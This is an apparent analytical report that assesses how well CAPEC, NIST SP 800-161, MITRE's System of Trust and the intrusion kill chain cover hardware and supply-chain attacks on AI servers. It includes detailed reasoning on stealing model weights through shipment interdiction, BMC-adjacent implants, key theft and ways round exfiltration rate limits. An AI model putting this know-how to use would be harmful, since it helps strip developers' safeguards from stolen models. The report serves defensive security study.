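# CAPEC, NIST SP 800-161 and the MITRE System of Trust as models of physical and hardware threats to AI systems

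## How hardware attacks reach AI systems, and what it means for a framework to cover them

A hardware attack works through a machine's physical parts, or through the people and companies who handle them. For instance, an attacker may alter a chip before it leaves the factory or open a server while it waits in a warehouse. Three US frameworks deal with such attacks: CAPEC (the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), Special Publication 800-161 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the US standards agency), and the System of Trust from MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that also maintains CAPEC. All three concern computing equipment in general. How well they serve an organisation whose servers hold an advanced AI model depends on what those servers contain and who has physical access to them.

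### What there is to steal

A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers using huge amounts of data until the model performs well, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, a US research organisation, put the weights of leading models at terabytes of storage in its 2024 study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Both models are now old, but the gap between training and running costs explains the appeal of theft, because a thief can run the model without paying to train it.

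Someone who steals a model's weights can escape the developer's safeguards, as Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. The thief can run the model outside the developer's service, where the developer cannot monitor requests, and can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous ones. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small and many employees have to know it.

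Weights are also a single digital artefact, so an attacker needs only one complete copy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with a laboratory's know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

A trained model runs on servers built around accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do most of the computing for AI training and use. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes how storage systems hold the model and how, during use, its weights sit in high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers package this memory together with the accelerator, which often has to reload the weights for each token it produces. An attacker who controls a component between storage and the accelerator may be able to read the weights or the keys that protect them.

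Other components matter because of the control they have over the machine. Each server's motherboard has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor that administrators use to monitor, restart and update the server remotely. The BMC runs independently of the operating system and, like the network cards and GPUs, has its own firmware (the software built into a component). Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Nevo believed that GPU firmware usually goes unaudited.

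AI systems have many parts to worry about. A single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and about a million components in all, according to Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems*.

### One server from design to disposal

Goldman Sachs and Intel staff wrote in a 2020 white paper, *The Next Security Frontier*, that a typical component or system changes hands dozens of times between conception and retirement. The same is true of AI equipment. When NVIDIA (2026) announced full production of Vera Rubin, it cited hundreds of partners in more than 350 factories across 30 countries, and listed its reliance on other firms to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products as a business risk.

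A component's provenance is the record of where it came from and who has held it. In the NIST practice guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022) include in that record any changes made inside the device. They observe that buyers typically accept a delivered machine's provenance without a technical check.

Suppose a laboratory orders an AI server. The first stage is design, when the accelerator's designers have access to the circuit, as do the firms that license circuit blocks to them and the makers of their design software. The Goldman Sachs and Intel paper warns of altered schematics and compromised design tools at this stage. An attacker can already add an implant, which is a component, circuit or piece of firmware secretly added to equipment to serve an attacker. Researchers call an implant in a chip's circuitry a hardware Trojan, and one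 that enters the design will be in every chip made from it.

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Other firms may then package and test the chips. The foundry could change the circuit without telling the designer, and the tests after manufacture could catch the change, but not reliably. Guo and Tomlinson report that many chips with accidental defects already pass, and a fault designed to stay hidden should be more likely to do so.

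Assembly involves far more people. Server makers and their subcontractors mount the chips on boards, add drives and network cards, and load firmware, and each part they buy has its own supply chain. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the dependence of AI data centres on some Chinese-made components as a lasting vulnerability. Counterfeits, which are parts passed off as a particular maker's genuine product, also enter at this stage. They may be merely shoddy, or they may carry an implant. Shortages make counterfeits easier to pass off. When a factory fire or a pandemic cuts supply, manufacturers substitute parts to deliver on time, and buyers who are used to substitutions have less reason to question one. Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as poorly secured and blame intense demand.

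After the server ships, warehouse staff, freight companies and often a reseller handle it. The danger at this stage is interdiction, which means intercepting equipment between maker and buyer to alter, replace or track it. Microsoft's *Guarding against supply chain attacks* (2020) describes how saboteurs divert the hardware, unpack and modify it in a secure place, repackage it and put it back in transit before the delay raises suspicion. Microsoft was describing transit between factories, but the same method would work on the last leg to the customer. Microsoft judges "seeding", or tampering on the factory floor, to be much harder than interdiction. The choice presumably also depends on whether the attacker wants to reach many buyers at once through a factory or single out one by diverting a shipment.

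During installation, the owner's staff, contractors and sometimes the supplier's technicians have physical access to the server. Installation is also the buyer's best chance to check what has arrived. One method relies on attestation, in which a device provides a verifiable signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. In a prototype that Boyens and colleagues built with Dell, HP, Intel and other firms, the manufacturer stores a signed description of the machine inside it, and the buyer compares that description with the parts present. The Goldman Sachs and Intel paper acknowledges that attestation covers only components that can report on themselves. It can therefore miss a chip that an attacker has added.

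Hardware can also be attacked during its years of operation and repair. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly. Repairs therefore bring in a steady flow of technicians and spare parts, and each part has its own provenance. Someone with access to a working machine may also be able to attack it without supplying a part. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes attack of 2021, which let someone with physical access to a GPU extract entire models from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the computer. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin racks encrypt data on their high-speed links, which reduces this risk, but older servers may stay in service for some time.

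At disposal, a server goes to recyclers, waste contractors or a second-hand buyer. The accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the drives keep their data. *Picking AI’s brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts electronic waste among the physical routes to model weights.

### Theft, sabotage and tracking

Guo and Tomlinson write that attackers, including states, target hardware to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, so it is a means to an end. Theft and sabotage are aims, as is tracking.

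To steal a secret, a hardware implant has to access it and then send it out of the device. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates both steps on wireless devices with AI accelerators. A hardware Trojan hid the weights, a little at a time, in the device's ordinary radio transmissions, and a nearby receiver collected the pieces until it had them all. The attack worked on four models of different types and sizes.

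This is harder in a data centre, because servers do not normally have a radio an attacker could use and the models are much larger. Sending one terabyte at a steady one megabit per second would take about three months, and RAND assumes that the size of the models makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. An attacker might do better to use a server implant to steal a password or an encryption key, which is tiny, and have an accomplice copy the weights over the network. A search only for hardware that sends out weights would miss such an implant.

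RAND's study covers only theft, but hardware attacks can also sabotage AI systems, which doesn't require sending data out of the machine. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, a 2026 paper, assumes that a malicious foundry or circuit supplier tampers with the multiply-accumulate unit, the circuit that does an accelerator's basic arithmetic, so that it wears out early. The attacker intends the chip to pass the designer's final tests and start making errors later, in use. Monitoring network traffic would not reveal this attack. Trojans in GPUs could also corrupt a model or plant a backdoor in it, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*.

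Tracking means learning where equipment goes and who ends up using it. A tracker needs no access to data and can sit in the packaging. Guo and Tomlinson do not list tracking among the aims, but it can help an attacker achieve the others, because anyone who wants to tamper with one laboratory's servers must first find out which crates are going there.

### Four kinds of framework and four questions

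CAPEC is a list of attack patterns, each of which describes a general way of attacking, with its prerequisites and countermeasures. NIST SP 800-161 gives buyers a set of controls, which are specific safeguards such as inspecting delivered equipment. MITRE's System of Trust uses questions about suppliers and products to rate them. The intrusion kill chain, an older model included here for comparison, treats an attack as an ordered series of steps, any of which the defender can block.

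CAPEC, NIST SP 800-161 and the MITRE System of Trust are different kinds of document, and saying that one of them "covers" interdiction may only mean that the topic appears somewhere in it. Four questions about coverage make the claim more precise. The examples in the table all concern an implant soldered to a server's circuit board during shipment.

| Coverage question | What a full answer might look like |
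|---|---|
| Does the framework name the attack? | An entry describes adding a component to a finished server before the buyer receives it. |
| Does it place the attack in the equipment's life? | The entry assigns the attack to shipment, after assembly and before installation. |
| Does it say what to do? | The buyer should compare the delivered board with the maker's reference photographs. |
| Does it say which attacker that would stop? | The comparison should catch a criminal's clumsy addition, but perhaps not a state's chip hidden inside the board. |

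The ratings based on these questions are this report's judgements, and another reader could defend a different rating in some cases. The frameworks' publishers do not grade their work this way.

Boyens and colleagues illustrate the questions with an invented case. A company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before. Under pressure to avoid downtime, it installs them at night and on weekends with help from the reseller's technicians. The new servers are 25% slower than the old ones, and the security team later notices them contacting addresses in foreign countries where the company does no business. An investigation finds counterfeit components, some of them still in the reseller's warehouse, and embedded malware that lets attackers take control of the servers. The company decides to demand more provenance information and to change supplier.

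The case clearly identifies the attack as counterfeit hardware containing malware, but only partly identifies where it entered the supply chain. Investigators trace the parts back no further than the reseller's stock, so the counterfeits could have entered at the factory or in transit. The case includes a response to the attack but covers the attacker less well. It lists industrial spies and cyber criminals as the source of the threat, without indicating whether a better-funded attacker would get past the new supplier too.

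The case also includes an inconsistent risk calculation. It multiplies a 30% chance of successful infiltration by a 40% chance that the compromise goes undetected and rates the result as high. The product is 12%, below the 25% that counts as acceptable in the same calculation. The numbers are illustrative, but a buyer who copied the method could conclude that the original servers had been safe enough to install.

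## The intrusion kill chain and what it records of a hardware attack

The intrusion kill chain comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) at the US defence company Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*, they described how well-funded groups broke into networks over campaigns lasting years. They thought defenders usually responded too late, after the break-in. US military doctrine already divided an attack on a target into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and called this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole attack. Hutchins and colleagues applied the idea to intruders, so the defender's job is to make a step fail. Lockheed Martin still promotes the model, and its *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* keeps the original seven steps.

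### Seven steps and a table of defences

An intruder begins with reconnaissance, choosing a target and learning about it, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites. In weaponisation, the intruder packs a remote-control program and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) into a harmless-looking file such as a PDF. Delivery gets the file to the victim. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's response team saw this happen mostly through email attachments, websites and USB drives. In exploitation, the hidden code runs, and installation then puts a backdoor on the machine so that the intruder can keep access to it. In command and control, the machine contacts a server on the internet to receive instructions. The intruder can pursue the original objective only after these six steps, typically by collecting data and sending it out.

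Hutchins and colleagues list defences against each step in a table with columns for detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Against exploitation, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect the hidden code, and a patch can deny the attack by removing the flaw it needs. Against command and control, a firewall can block the connection or a "tarpit" can slow it down. Many cells are empty, including the whole "destroy" column. Apart from the "vigilant user" who spots a suspicious email, the defences are all software or network equipment.

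The paper's central claim is that one successful defence at any step stops the attack. Its main evidence is three emails that the response team caught in March 2009. The first two carried PDFs that exploited a flaw Adobe had disclosed but not yet patched. The third came almost three weeks later from a new sender, with a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown even to Microsoft, so no patch existed. But the intruders had reused an internet address from the second email and the backdoor from both earlier attempts, so the defenders were able to block the attack.

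This works only if the defender observes some part of the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues allow for steps that nobody observed at the time. When analysts detect an intrusion at one step, they can assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and should reconstruct them to block the next attempt at an earlier step. Email suits this method well because the message contains traces of how the intruder prepared it. In the 2009 case, all three files used the same simple encryption.

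### An implanted server, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants the model weights of a laboratory that has ordered new servers. The attacker diverts a crate, solders a small chip to a server's motherboard where it can reach the baseboard management controller (BMC), and sends the crate on to the laboratory. The chip is meant to steal an encryption key.

| Step | What happens | Could the buyer notice? |
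|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker learns from a reseller or freight company which crates are going to the laboratory. | No, unless the other company notices and tells the buyer. |
| Weaponisation | The attacker builds a chip to fit that model of motherboard. | No. |
| Delivery | A lorry brings the altered server to the loading dock. | Yes, by inspecting the board, and possibly through attestation. |
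| Exploitation | The chip starts working when staff switch the server on. | Perhaps, if it alters firmware that the server checks at start-up. |
| Installation | The attacker did this with a soldering iron, before delivery. | Only the result, not the act. |
| Command and control | The chip contacts the attacker, if it needs orders. | Yes, if it uses the monitored network. |
| Actions on objectives | The chip reads the key and sends it out. | Perhaps, but a key is very small. |

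Reconnaissance, weaponisation and installation all take place out of the buyer's sight, and installation comes before delivery. The change of order is not a serious problem in itself. Microsoft acknowledges in its guide to the kill chain that attackers do not always follow every stage, and a "unified" version from 2017 has 18 stages. The buyer's late involvement matters more. Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) warns of attacks that begin before the user first turns a system on, and by then the attacker in this example has completed four of the seven steps.

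Delivery is the first step at which the buyer could detect an implanted server. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that the first three steps happen out of sight, where security staff cannot influence them. This seems right about reconnaissance and weaponisation but wrong about delivery, because the server arrives at the buyer's own loading dock, where staff can open it.

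The defences that Hutchins and colleagues list against delivery are mostly filters for email and web traffic, so a buyer who followed their table would not check the server when it arrived. The table's main defence against the next two steps is monitoring software on the server, but this normally runs within the operating system, which the BMC bypasses. The buyer's first chance to detect the chip would therefore come at command and control, when it communicates over the network. If the chip was added at the factory, even opening the server might not help much, since every board of that model could carry it and the buyer would have no clean board to compare it with.

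The argument from repetition is also weaker for hardware, because someone who tampers with a shipment may need to succeed only once, whereas email intruders try repeatedly. The method becomes useful again if the buyer finds an implant. Staff can then search the other servers for the same chip and check which warehouses the affected ones all passed through.

The kill chain does badly on the four coverage questions. It does not name the attack, and it cannot show when in the server's life the attack happens, because its steps follow the attacker. Its advice applies only once the implant communicates. Hutchins and colleagues meant the defences to stop capable and persistent groups, but their evidence concerns groups that reuse their tools. This is a harsh test for the kill chain, which was offered as a model of espionage over computer networks and not as guidance for buying servers. *Supply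 Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013) has the opposite gap, as it covers how an attacker plants a backdoor before delivery but not how the attacker later uses it.

### The implant still has to get the secret out

The best argument for the kill chain is that the buyer may be able to stop an attack without seeing its early steps. An implant that steals data has to get the data out, and if the buyer can reliably prevent that, the theft fails however well the attacker hid the chip.

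Apple (2018) used this reasoning in a letter to Congress, in which it denied a Bloomberg Businessweek story alleging that malicious chips had compromised its servers. According to Bloomberg, the servers had made outbound connections. Apple replied that its security tools continuously scan for such traffic and had never found any. This is decent evidence against the chip Bloomberg described, but much weaker evidence against one that communicates in some other way or stays silent for years.

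Model weights strengthen the argument because they are so large. The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

T = 8S / R

Here T is the time in seconds, S the size in bytes and R the speed in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending a terabyte at 1 Mbit/s (a million bits per second) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 Mbit/s it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. A security team has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that lasts three months, but one that starts in the evening at the faster speed could finish before anyone investigates. The defence therefore depends on how much data can leave unnoticed.

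Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold its weights. It expected the limits to become low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught, even after compromising much of the system. Such limits would help against an implant that nobody suspects. However, Anthropic aimed its protections at the time mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and a group that can intercept and rebuild a server in transit may well work for a state.

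A cap on the total data leaving a data centre is stricter than a limit on the rate. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB ever leaves, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. A tight cap is awkward because customers still need to receive the model's answers. The paper proposes compressing the answers, since text generally compresses much better than weights.

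However, weights can be compressed to some extent, so a theft could take less than 93 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a thief who compresses the weights before sending them and a defender who has a fixed probability p of detecting the theft each day. A theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a figure chosen here for illustration, a 93-day transfer has less than a 1% chance of success. Compressing the weights tenfold cuts the transfer to about nine days and raises the chance to 62%. The fixed daily probability is a simplification. The transfer rate may not affect detection, but a thief in a hurry would probably raise the rate and become more conspicuous.

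### Small secrets and other ways out

An encryption key is commonly only 256 bits long, so it lacks the protection that the weights get from their size. Sending it takes about a quarter of a millisecond at 1 Mbit/s and a little over four minutes at one bit per second. No limit on the data rate that still allowed a data centre to serve customers would stop an attacker from sending out the key.

A thief with the key also needs the encrypted weights, which are as large as the unencrypted ones, so the attack still includes one large transfer. But that transfer could happen somewhere with weaker protection, such as a backup site, or the thief could buy discarded drives from a recycler. Traffic from the implanted server would look normal throughout. To defend against this, the laboratory has to guard encrypted copies almost as carefully as the originals, which removes much of the reason for encrypting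 them.

Data can also leave without crossing the network that the buyer monitors. Servers seldom have a suitable radio, unlike the wireless devices that Barbaza and colleagues attacked. An implant could include its own, although distance and metal racks would make reception harder. In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025) added malicious components to a NASA simulation of a small satellite. The components evaded testing and sent telemetry through covert channels that bypassed monitoring on the ground. A data centre is easier to defend than a satellite in one respect, because its owner can physically inspect the hardware.

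A technician paid by the attacker can also carry stolen data out. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and where hardware fails daily, nobody is likely to question a person removing a part. An implant that stores stolen data until someone collects it needs no outbound connection. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a competent espionage team inside a large cloud company could extract weights from a running machine, given unlimited physical access. The post offers an opinion and doesn't demonstrate the attack, but it identifies a group of people whom limits on network traffic do little to restrain.

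Watching the exits is still worthwhile because it catches careless attackers and makes better ones work harder, but it should not be the only check. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) makes a similar point about software, that even a perfect detector cannot reconstruct a whole attack from a single stream of data if some of the evidence never enters that stream. It also cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that only 0.2% of initial intrusions came directly from a supply-chain compromise. This is a reason to spend most of a security budget on ordinary intrusions, as the kill chain encourages, although investigators can count only the compromises that somebody has found.

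### Hardware in MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE ATT&CK, to which some of CAPEC's attack patterns link, is a more detailed table of intruder behaviour. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the intruder's goals. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* says these have no fixed order, unlike the steps of the kill chain. The current version, v20, was released in October 2026 and has 227 techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). One of them, *Hardware Additions*, covers devices that someone physically connects to a system or network. As worded earlier in 2026, the entry describes public reports of such attacks as "scarce" and gives one example, a group that plugged cheap laptops and other small devices into its targets' networks. It recommends looking for newly connected devices, which would probably miss a chip that was there when the server first started. A sub-technique,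 *Compromise Hardware Supply Chain*, fits the implanted server better because it covers manipulation before the final customer receives the product. The broader entry above it, *Supply Chain Compromise*, also lists "shipment interdiction", but its examples concern software and compromised service providers. ATT&CK has better coverage of how intruders get data out, with techniques for sending it by radio, carrying it out on a device and keeping transfers small enough to avoid alerts. MITRE relies mainly on public incident reports, which may explain why the hardware entries have so little detail. An older version of the supply-chain entry recommended physically inspecting hardware for tampering. By August 2026 that advice had been removed, and the remaining checks covered firmware, start-up and the list of installed components, all of which a chip could pass if it changed none of these.

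## CAPEC's attack patterns for supply chains, hardware and buildings

CAPEC covers hardware attacks in more detail than ATT&CK does, although it began with software in 2007. Miller described it in 2013 as a public catalogue of typical ways to exploit software, paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security. MITRE had already added 75 attack patterns on physical security, supply chains and social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) in version 1.6, according to its *News & Events* (2010). The catalogue has grown slowly since, from 453 patterns in version 2.5, according to MITRE, to 559 in the current version.

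### Levels, categories and entries

MITRE's *Supply Chain Risks* defines attack patterns at three levels of detail. A meta pattern describes a kind of attack abstractly, often without naming a particular technology, and suits people who are still designing a system. A standard pattern describes one technique, which is often part of a larger attack. A detailed pattern applies a technique to a particular technology and gives the full sequence of steps.

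The patterns for maintenance and repair show how each level narrows the one above it. The meta pattern "hardware integrity attack" covers any change an attacker makes to installed equipment by exploiting how its owner maintains it. Beneath it, the standard pattern "malicious hardware update" covers only malicious parts that arrive during an upgrade or replacement. In the detailed pattern beneath that, "server motherboard compromise", the attacker puts malware in the motherboard's flash memory.

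MITRE also groups patterns into 21 categories, such as hardware or physical security, and arranges them in 13 views, one of which follows the stages of a product's life. The same pattern can appear in several places. MITRE points out that a category is not itself an attack, and the category pages contain no steps or countermeasures. The existence of a "hardware" category is therefore very weak evidence of how well CAPEC covers any particular hardware attack.

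CAPEC's useful material is in its entries for individual patterns. A full entry has a description, ratings for likelihood and severity, the steps of the attack (its "execution flow"), the conditions and skills the attacker needs, countermeasures, an example and references. It also links to broader and narrower patterns, and sometimes to ATT&CK or the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's companion list of the flaws that attackers exploit. In 2020 MITRE linked 49 of CWE's 72 new hardware flaws to CAPEC patterns.

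### Swapping a part in transit

The pattern closest to interdiction is MITRE's *CAPEC-522*, on malicious hardware component replacement. The attacker swaps a genuine part for a counterfeit or altered one in the distribution channel, to disrupt the system or open it to further attack once the buyer has installed it. CAPEC-522 is a standard pattern whose parent is the meta pattern "manipulation during distribution".

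MITRE divides the attack into three phases. In the "explore" phase, the attacker chooses a system and a part that could be swapped, by reading datasheets or by buying the same system and taking it apart. Identification numbers on the chips help show what each one does. The attacker also buys a system to track its delivery route, and looks for warehouses that store finished systems. In the "experiment" phase, the attacker designs or obtains a part that does the original's job and something extra, then tests it on a purchased system. In the "exploit" phase, the only step is to swap the part.

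These steps require at least one system for the attacker to practise on, which the kill chain leaves out. A complete AI rack is expensive, and its makers tend to know their customers, so getting one quietly could be difficult. A single motherboard or network card of the right model should be much easier to buy.

The attacker also needs physical access after the system has left the manufacturer and before the buyer deploys it. The attack requires knowledge of the system's design and the ability to manufacture replacement hardware, and MITRE rates the skill level for both as high.

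In MITRE's example, the attacker intercepts a system during shipment and replaces its "math processor card". The new card works just like the old one, but it also lets the attacker communicate with the system remotely and use it to reach other systems on the buyer's network. The wording is dated, but an AI accelerator is much the same kind of maths processor. Swapping one would be harder now, because only a few companies could make a part that performs like a leading accelerator. An attacker would probably replace something simpler near it, such as a network card or the board that carries the BMC.

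MITRE rates the likelihood of the attack as low and its typical severity as high, without giving a basis for either. According to the entry's history, the likelihood rating last changed in November 2015. The low rating is a poor guide for a laboratory that holds valuable model weights, because an attacker could single out its orders. It is plausible for computers in general, since few buyers' shipments are worth intercepting.

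The entry has three countermeasures:

- Suppliers should use trusted means of shipping, such as vetted and insured couriers.
- They should protect critical components in transit with "state-of-the-art anti-tamper devices".
- They should use packaging that resists or reveals tampering, such as coatings for circuit boards, tape, paint, sensors and seals, and someone should inspect the components on arrival.

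This advice is sensible, but much of it concerns the crate. Saboteurs with time to unpack and repackage a server, as in Microsoft's account, could presumably replace the tape too. A coating over the circuit board is harder to restore, because the attacker has to remove it to reach the solder points. Vetting should deter a dishonest driver, but it does little if a government orders the courier to hand over a shipment. CAPEC-522 also doesn't list what the inspector should look for, although CAPEC's format has a place for indicators, the signs that an attack has happened.

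CAPEC-522 still does much better than the kill chain on the coverage questions. It is clearest on timing, placing the attack between the factory and the buyer. It also names the attack almost exactly, but it describes replacing a part, and the implanted server from the earlier example has an extra chip. The server fits only if the altered motherboard counts as the replacement part. The trackers that US authorities reportedly hid in shipments of AI servers in 2025 fit even less well, because they replaced nothing.

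CAPEC-522 is weakest in its treatment of the attacker. The skill ratings imply a capable and well-equipped group, but MITRE does not indicate whether the countermeasures would stop one. The entry also ends with the swap, after which MITRE mentions only "a variety of follow up attacks". The kill chain becomes useful at about this point, so a defender could reasonably use CAPEC-522 for threats up to delivery and the kill chain for what follows.

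### Miller's catalogue for weapons buyers

MITRE added CAPEC-522 in June 2014. Its main reference is Miller's report, which MITRE produced for the Department of Defense six months earlier. The report is for engineers who oversee weapon system purchases. It covers "malicious insertion", in which an attacker plants or substitutes hardware, software, firmware or false information while a system is in development, production or maintenance.

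Miller describes 41 attack patterns, each with 12 attributes. Besides an identifying number and references, these are:

- the point in the supply chain where the attack happens, and the phase of the purchase;
- what the attacker inserts, what the attacker does, and how;
- who the attacker is, the goal, and the impact;
- the threat and the vulnerability.

The last pair, threat and vulnerability, adds little because it mostly repeats what the attacker does and how. Miller more or less acknowledges this in a worked example.

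The interdiction entry, A2, describes an attacker replacing legitimate hardware with "faulty counterfeit or tampered hardware" in the distribution channel, in nearly the same words as CAPEC-522. A2 is shorter and has no sequence of steps. However, it identifies the attackers as people who package, ship, receive or transfer the equipment, whereas CAPEC-522 doesn't identify them. This omission matters to defenders because using vetted couriers protects much better against a dishonest warehouse worker than against an intelligence service.

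Entry A15 fits the implanted server better than A2 because it covers intercepting a part in transit or at a transfer point "for the purpose of substitution or manipulation", and soldering a chip to a motherboard is manipulation. In CAPEC, only the abstract parent of CAPEC-522 is as broad.

### Disclosure, the missing goal

Miller gives each attack one or more of four goals: disruption, corruption, disclosure and destruction. Stealing model weights is disclosure, which is a goal in only 12 of the 41 entries, while corruption is a goal in 38. Six entries are mainly about intercepting parts or swapping them on their way from a supplier (A2, A11, A12, A15, A23 and A33), and none of them lists disclosure. A2, for example, lists disruption and corruption.

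The likely reason is that the customer, a buyer of weapon systems, worries first that they will fail when needed. Miller's introduction warns of "time bombs" that degrade or alter a system's performance. An interdicted part could also be used to steal data, and the impact of A2 "can vary widely" depending on what the tampered hardware can do.

The gap matters because Miller expects users to find the attacks relevant to them by sorting the catalogue by whichever attribute they choose. Someone protecting model weights would naturally select the entries with disclosure as a goal, and would miss all six interception entries.

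The selection would keep entry A5, in which an attacker embeds malware in a replacement server motherboard, for example in its flash memory. A5 lists disclosure, and the attack can happen in shipment, at a hardware developer or at an assembly site. Of the 41 patterns, A5 is probably the best match for an attack on AI servers. Its source is a 2010 post on Slashdot, a technology news site, about infected motherboards that Dell had shipped. CAPEC's "server motherboard compromise" is very similar, although MITRE files it under maintenance.

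Miller also excluded some subjects altogether, including attacks on a system in operation, whether they come over the network, from an insider or through physical access. The catalogue therefore doesn't cover the theft of model weights itself, because a server holds no weights until the laboratory loads a model onto it, and by then the system is in operation.

Another exclusion is "malicious extraction", the theft of technology or intellectual property from the supply chain. The companies that make and ship servers do not normally hold model weights, so this exclusion has limited effect on the coverage of weight theft. But they do hold circuit diagrams and firmware, which would help an attacker build a convincing replacement part. Attacks on a supplier's shipping and receiving software are also out of scope, though they could reveal which crates are going to which laboratory.

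MITRE words CAPEC-522 more broadly. The attacker may want "additional compromise" as well as disruption, and the card in the example communicates with its owner, but the entry does not mention stolen data. A laboratory can use the pattern to analyze the hardware swap, but it has to work out how data would be stolen, perhaps with ATT&CK's exfiltration techniques.

### Frameworks that borrow from each other

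Miller built the catalogue mainly from CAPEC, NIST SP 800-30 (a guide to assessing security risks) and the catalogue behind Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA), a method MITRE had developed from its work on government information systems. The references in the 41 entries show roughly which material came from which source.

| Main source of the entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Several sources, including interviews with supply-chain risk specialists | 19 |
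| TARA | 8 |
| CAPEC | 6 |
| NIST SP 800-30 | 4 |
| Web posts and news stories | 4 |

Nearly half the catalogue therefore rests on interviews and other sources that Miller does not identify. Practitioners may well know about unpublished attacks, but a reader cannot tell whether an entry describes an attack that happened or one that an interviewee feared.

Miller's work and CAPEC also draw on each other. Miller's attack A33, in which an attacker swaps a part during packaging and distribution, comes from CAPEC-439, the meta pattern above CAPEC-522, and MITRE then cited Miller in CAPEC-522. Miller's interdiction attack, A2, came from NIST SP 800-30 and TARA instead. The three countermeasures in CAPEC-522 match two of Miller's, which came from TARA, almost word for word, even after MITRE updated the CAPEC countermeasures in 2021.

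Miller expected both countermeasures to bring a "significant" reduction in risk, at low cost for tamper protection and medium cost for trusted shipping. The only support for either is a reference to TARA, so the advice in CAPEC-522 comes from a single MITRE catalogue, with no published test of whether the seals or the couriers work.

Miller's appendix has 20 countermeasures, and some that CAPEC-522 leaves out would suit an AI laboratory. One is "acquirer anonymity", buying standard parts in bulk or through a blind purchase so that an attacker cannot tell who will use them. A laboratory that orders thousands of racks could hardly hide its existence, but it might hide which crates contain the servers that will run its best model. Another is electromagnetic or thermal analysis, which compares the emissions of a delivered circuit with those of a known good one and might detect an extra chip that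 a visual inspection misses. Miller rates the cost of this analysis as high.

Some people worked on more than one framework. Miller credits the entries based on CAPEC to Bob Martin, presumably the Robert A. Martin who managed the CWE and CAPEC programme in 2010. He gave a talk on CAPEC and the System of Trust at a CAPEC users' meeting in February 2022, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2023).

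Borrowing is normal in a field with few public cases, and it keeps the terms consistent, but it makes agreement between the frameworks weak evidence. If NIST's risk guide, Miller and CAPEC all list counterfeit parts swapped in transit, that is closer to one source than to three independent ones. An attack missing from the earliest lists could easily be missing from all of them.

Miller checked the catalogue for gaps against a Department of Defense guide with 32 key practices for managing supply-chain risk. Each practice corresponded to at least one attack. This shows that the catalogue covers the attacks people already defended against, but the check could not reveal a missing attack if nobody had yet written a practice for it. The only reference in CAPEC-522 from outside MITRE is Microsoft's 2020 account of interdiction, which MITRE seems to have added in February 2022, when it revised the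 steps and the example.

### Few patterns for shipment and delivery

In September 2022 MITRE added a view that sorts supply-chain patterns by stage of a product's life. The stages come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian networks. MITRE counts 51 patterns in the view, about 9% of the catalogue.

| Stage | Patterns | Examples |
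|---|---|---|
| Design | 7 | Altered specifications for a chip |
| Development and production | 20 | Counterfeit parts in assembly; tampered software tools |
| Distribution | 4 | Replaced hardware; software planted in transit |
| Acquisition and deployment | 1 | False data entered during configuration |
| Sustainment (maintenance and repair) | 35 | Malicious updates; counterfeit spare parts |
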